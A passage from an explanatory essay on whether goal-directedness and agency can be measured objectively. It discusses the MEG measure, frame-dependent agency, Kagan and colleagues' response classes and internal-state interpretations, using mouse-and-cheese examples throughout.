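But the rock's goal, like that of Dennett's lectern, takes only a few bits to state. To exclude the rock, the analyst also has to consider an equally short rule that doesn't mention goals, as Orseau and colleagues did with devices. The analyst still chooses which language to measure complexity in and how heavily to penalize it.

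MEG instead defines goals over variables that exclude the system's own actions. The rock can then have the goal of being in a certain place, but not of performing the act of staying there. If nothing counted as the rock's decision affects where it is, it scores zero. But an analyst who models the rock as choosing its place can give it a full score again. The observer still has to decide which variables count as actions and which as consequences.

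Rajcic and Søgaard test this with a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it moves. MEG gives the mouse zero for the goal of collecting black holes, because every move has the same result. But if the analyst treats falling in from the left and falling in from the right as different outcomes, the mouse can score well for preferring one of them.

### The choice of variables

On a firm floor, a mouse's final position simply copies its choice. The table shows MEG, in bits, when the goal can be any utility function of the variables at the top of each column:

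| | Final position | Whether it gets the cheese | Side of the cheese and final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect mouse | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mouse A | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Mouse that always goes left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin-tossing mouse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect mouse and the mouse that always goes left swap scores between the first two columns. In the last column, any mouse with a fixed rule gets the maximum score, because the rule itself can be the goal.

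MacDermott and colleagues warn about the same effect in language models. Suppose a model always picks the most likely next word from a list of 50,000. If the goal is to write exactly what the model writes in reply to a given prompt, the model scores 15.6 bits per word, or about 1,560 bits for a hundred words. A program that prints "the" a hundred times would score the same for printing that text. They conclude that scoring a language model against its own output would not be very informative.

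The opposite mistake is to leave out the variable that matters. Suppose a mouse always goes to the warmer side of the box, and which side is warmer is unrelated to where the cheese is. The mouse scores zero in every column of the table, like the coin-tosser, but it would score a full bit if the table had a column for temperature.

The score also depends on how much detail the analyst records. A mouse that always walks due east to its cheese can score at most 1 bit if the analyst records only left or right. If the analyst records eight compass directions and only east leads to the cheese, the mouse scores 3 bits for the same walk.

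MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG as a measure of how much evidence of goal-directedness a set of variables provides. A low score may mean only that the analyst chose the wrong variables. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cautions that a high score shows that behaviour fits some goal, but not that the goal is the system's own.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that an observer measuring agency always needs a *reference frame*, a set of commitments that the system itself doesn't settle. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' account of minimal agency into four properties and argue that each requires such a commitment.

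*Individuality* means that a boundary separates the system from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person holding it, depending on what the person is doing with it. Likewise, the boundary of a learning program could include its whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers of the network. Jiang showed in 2019 that even the program's optimal policy can depend on the choice of boundary.

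The coin-tossing mouse's score can depend on whether the coin counts as part of the mouse. If it does, the mouse acts at random and scores zero. If the coin is part of the surroundings and the target includes how it landed, the mouse always acts according to how the coin landed and scores a full bit.

The system must also be the *source of its action*. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, one could describe falling as the wall's action, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird flapping its wings, by contrast, seems to be the source of its own movement. Abel and colleagues point out that in Kenton and colleagues' method, which part of a causal model counts as the source depends on which variables the model contains.

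*Normativity* means having a goal. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, the observer needs a principle that doesn't come from the behaviour, such as simplicity or usefulness.

Finally, *adaptivity* means that the system's inputs change what it does in a way that counts as adapting. A mouse that always goes to whichever side has the cheese changes direction when the cheese moves, but it follows the same rule throughout, so by a stricter standard it never adapts. Kenton and colleagues use the stricter standard, requiring an agent to change its policy.

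Since agency requires all these properties, Abel and colleagues conclude that it depends on the frame too. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. Their supporting claims are also more modest than the conclusion might suggest. For example, they claim only that two plausible sets of variables sometimes lead to opposite verdicts about the source of action. In other cases, every plausible frame might lead to the same verdict. They also call the commitments arbitrary, but they suggest that predictive power might be a good reason to prefer one frame to another, in which case the choice would not be arbitrary.

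### How precisely to state a goal

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and several models may fit equally well.

Much of their case concerns how detailed a goal is. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later, or it might be satisfied with legal ownership. If a goal is a list of conditions, adding one more condition gives a different goal, and a measure would have to distinguish the two. They think this is very hard without exact definitions, which are impractical outside toy examples.

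Inside the mouse's box, many of these goals predict the same moves and so get the same score. But several of the questions could be tested by experiment, such as by replacing the cheese with another piece or making it available only later, and the results would be facts about the mouse. No experiment can determine how many of these tests a mouse must pass before we say that it "wants cheese", and nobody could run them all. The argument is therefore better support for the view that goals have no single correct level of detail than for the view that nothing about them is objective.

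Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as practical tools if users state the assumptions behind the measures and apply them only in suitable settings. They would rather simulate many interacting agents and observe features such as persistence, without first assuming that the agents have goals. They concede that such simulations may become outdated as people use AI systems in new ways. An observer would still have to decide what counts as persistence.

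### Relative quantities and better predictions

One reply to both papers is that a quantity can be relative and still be measurable. A passenger walking forward at 5 kilometres per hour on a train moving at 100 has a speed of 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the track, and both figures are matters of fact. Similarly, anyone can check a MEG score once the analyst has stated the system's boundary, the variables and the baseline.

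However, physicists can convert speeds from one frame to another, here by adding or subtracting 100. Nobody has a general conversion for agency. In the table of mice, a mouse that scores 0 for final position can score 0, 0.28 or 1 for the cheese. There are a few partial rules, but they only set limits. Adding a variable to the target can't lower the unknown-goal score, because all the old utility functions are still available. The theorem about pseudo-terminal goals also links scores for distant and nearby targets.

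Another reply is that some descriptions predict much better than others. Suppose a mouse has faced ten different mazes. The goal of making exactly those moves fits the record perfectly but, unlike the goal of getting cheese, doesn't predict what the mouse will do in an eleventh maze. McGregor and colleagues' trivial attributions cover the eleventh maze too, but only because the observer already knew everything the system would do and wrote it into the goal. When a short goal predicts behaviour in new situations, the observer has discovered something about the system.

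This is a good answer to the claim that any description is as good as any other, but an observer still has to choose what to predict. Knowing that the mouse likes cheese does little to help a carpenter predict when the floor will wear out. Two descriptions can also predict the mouse's behaviour equally well, as "it wants cheese" and "it wants something yellow" do if everything yellow in its world is cheese.

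### Rules that change themselves

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject the frame-dependent view because it would make agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system. They also argue that behaviour alone can't establish agency. If we infer agency only from behaviour, behaviour becomes our definition of it, and we can't distinguish an agent from a good imitation. Behaviour may also fail to show what a system can do, since the best poker player may lose because of bad cards, and a brain may be unable to act because its body can't move.

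The poker example doesn't show that we need to look inside the player, because we could watch more hands or deal different cards. The paralysed body is a stronger example, because varying the circumstances may never produce any behaviour to observe.

Kagan and colleagues propose a test based on how a system transforms its input I into a response R, with a random error ε:

| | Rule | What it means |
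|---|---|---|
| Class I | R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t) | The system scales the input by a factor α that doesn't depend on it, and has no memory |
| Class II | R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t) | A fixed rule T transforms the input, and the response can depend on past inputs |
| Class III | R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t, with T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t) | The system's responses change the rule for later inputs |

They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough. To illustrate the classes, they simulated a thermostatic switch, a *memristor* (an electrical component whose resistance depends on earlier voltages), and a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. They fed each a regular wave and plotted output against input. The switch produced two straight lines. The ordinary memristor repeatedly traced the same loop, which is a sign of memory. The self-adjusting memristor traced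 a loop that drifted because its response to the same input was changing.

The thermostat fits the scheme badly. The simulated switch turns on and off on a fixed schedule, so it doesn't react to temperature. The paper also puts "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although a bang-bang thermostat is an on/off thermostat.

A more serious problem is that one can redescribe a Class III system as a Class II system. Suppose a sensor multiplies its input by a sensitivity that starts at 1, and after each response divides the sensitivity by one plus that response. If the input is always 1, the responses are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on. If the rule is just multiplication by the current sensitivity, it changes after each response, so the sensor is in Class III. But if the sensitivity counts as memory, the complete rule (multiply, then update the sensitivity)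 never changes, so the sensor is in Class II.

Kagan and colleagues use the second kind of description for the ordinary memristor. Its resistance varies with an internal state, but they call its rule fixed because its equations stay the same. The equations of the adjustable memristor also stay the same, so a memristor's class depends on what the observer counts as rule and what as memory, much as Abel and colleagues say of adaptivity. The tests also use only inputs and outputs, so they still test behaviour, although under controlled conditions.

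### Evidence from inside

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers might be able to tell which variables a neural network pursues if they could work out the algorithm it has learned. This could reveal a target that nobody had thought to measure, and the finding might hold in conditions where the network's behaviour changes. In 2024, however, they considered such methods too immature and behavioural methods more practical.

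Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a definition based on whether the changes in a system's internal state are consistent with having beliefs about what it can't see and acting optimally on them. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world. Suppose a mouse can't see the cheese but gets independent whiffs, each of which points to the correct side 80% of the time. After one whiff from the left, its internal state should correspond to an 80% belief that the cheese is on the left, and after two, to 94%. If one whiff comes from each side, the belief should return to 50%. The mouse would go left after either one or two whiffs from the left, so its choice alone can't show whether its internal state distinguishes the two cases.

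But internal states need interpretation as well. McGregor and colleagues report that earlier work by Virgo and others found that a system's states need to meet only fairly weak conditions to be read as consistent beliefs. When such readings exist, there is more than one. Looking inside the system can therefore rule out some descriptions that fit the behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that only one will remain.

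Rajcic and Søgaard add that a system's goal may not be fully inside it. A mouse might learn to find cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow. They also cite brain recordings by El-Gaby and colleagues, in which cells in mice tracked the animal's progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that the mice didn't need to represent the goal explicitly to reach it. A researcher who searched only for a stored goal could miss goal-directed behaviour that was obvious from outside.

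Internal and behavioural evidence are most useful when each can check the other. If recordings suggest that the mouse is tracking something yellow, an experimenter can put yellow wax on one side of the box and white cheese on the other, with no smell from either. If the mouse goes to the wax, that confirms what the recordings suggested. If it goes to the cheese, the recordings may reflect something that the mouse notices but doesn't pursue.
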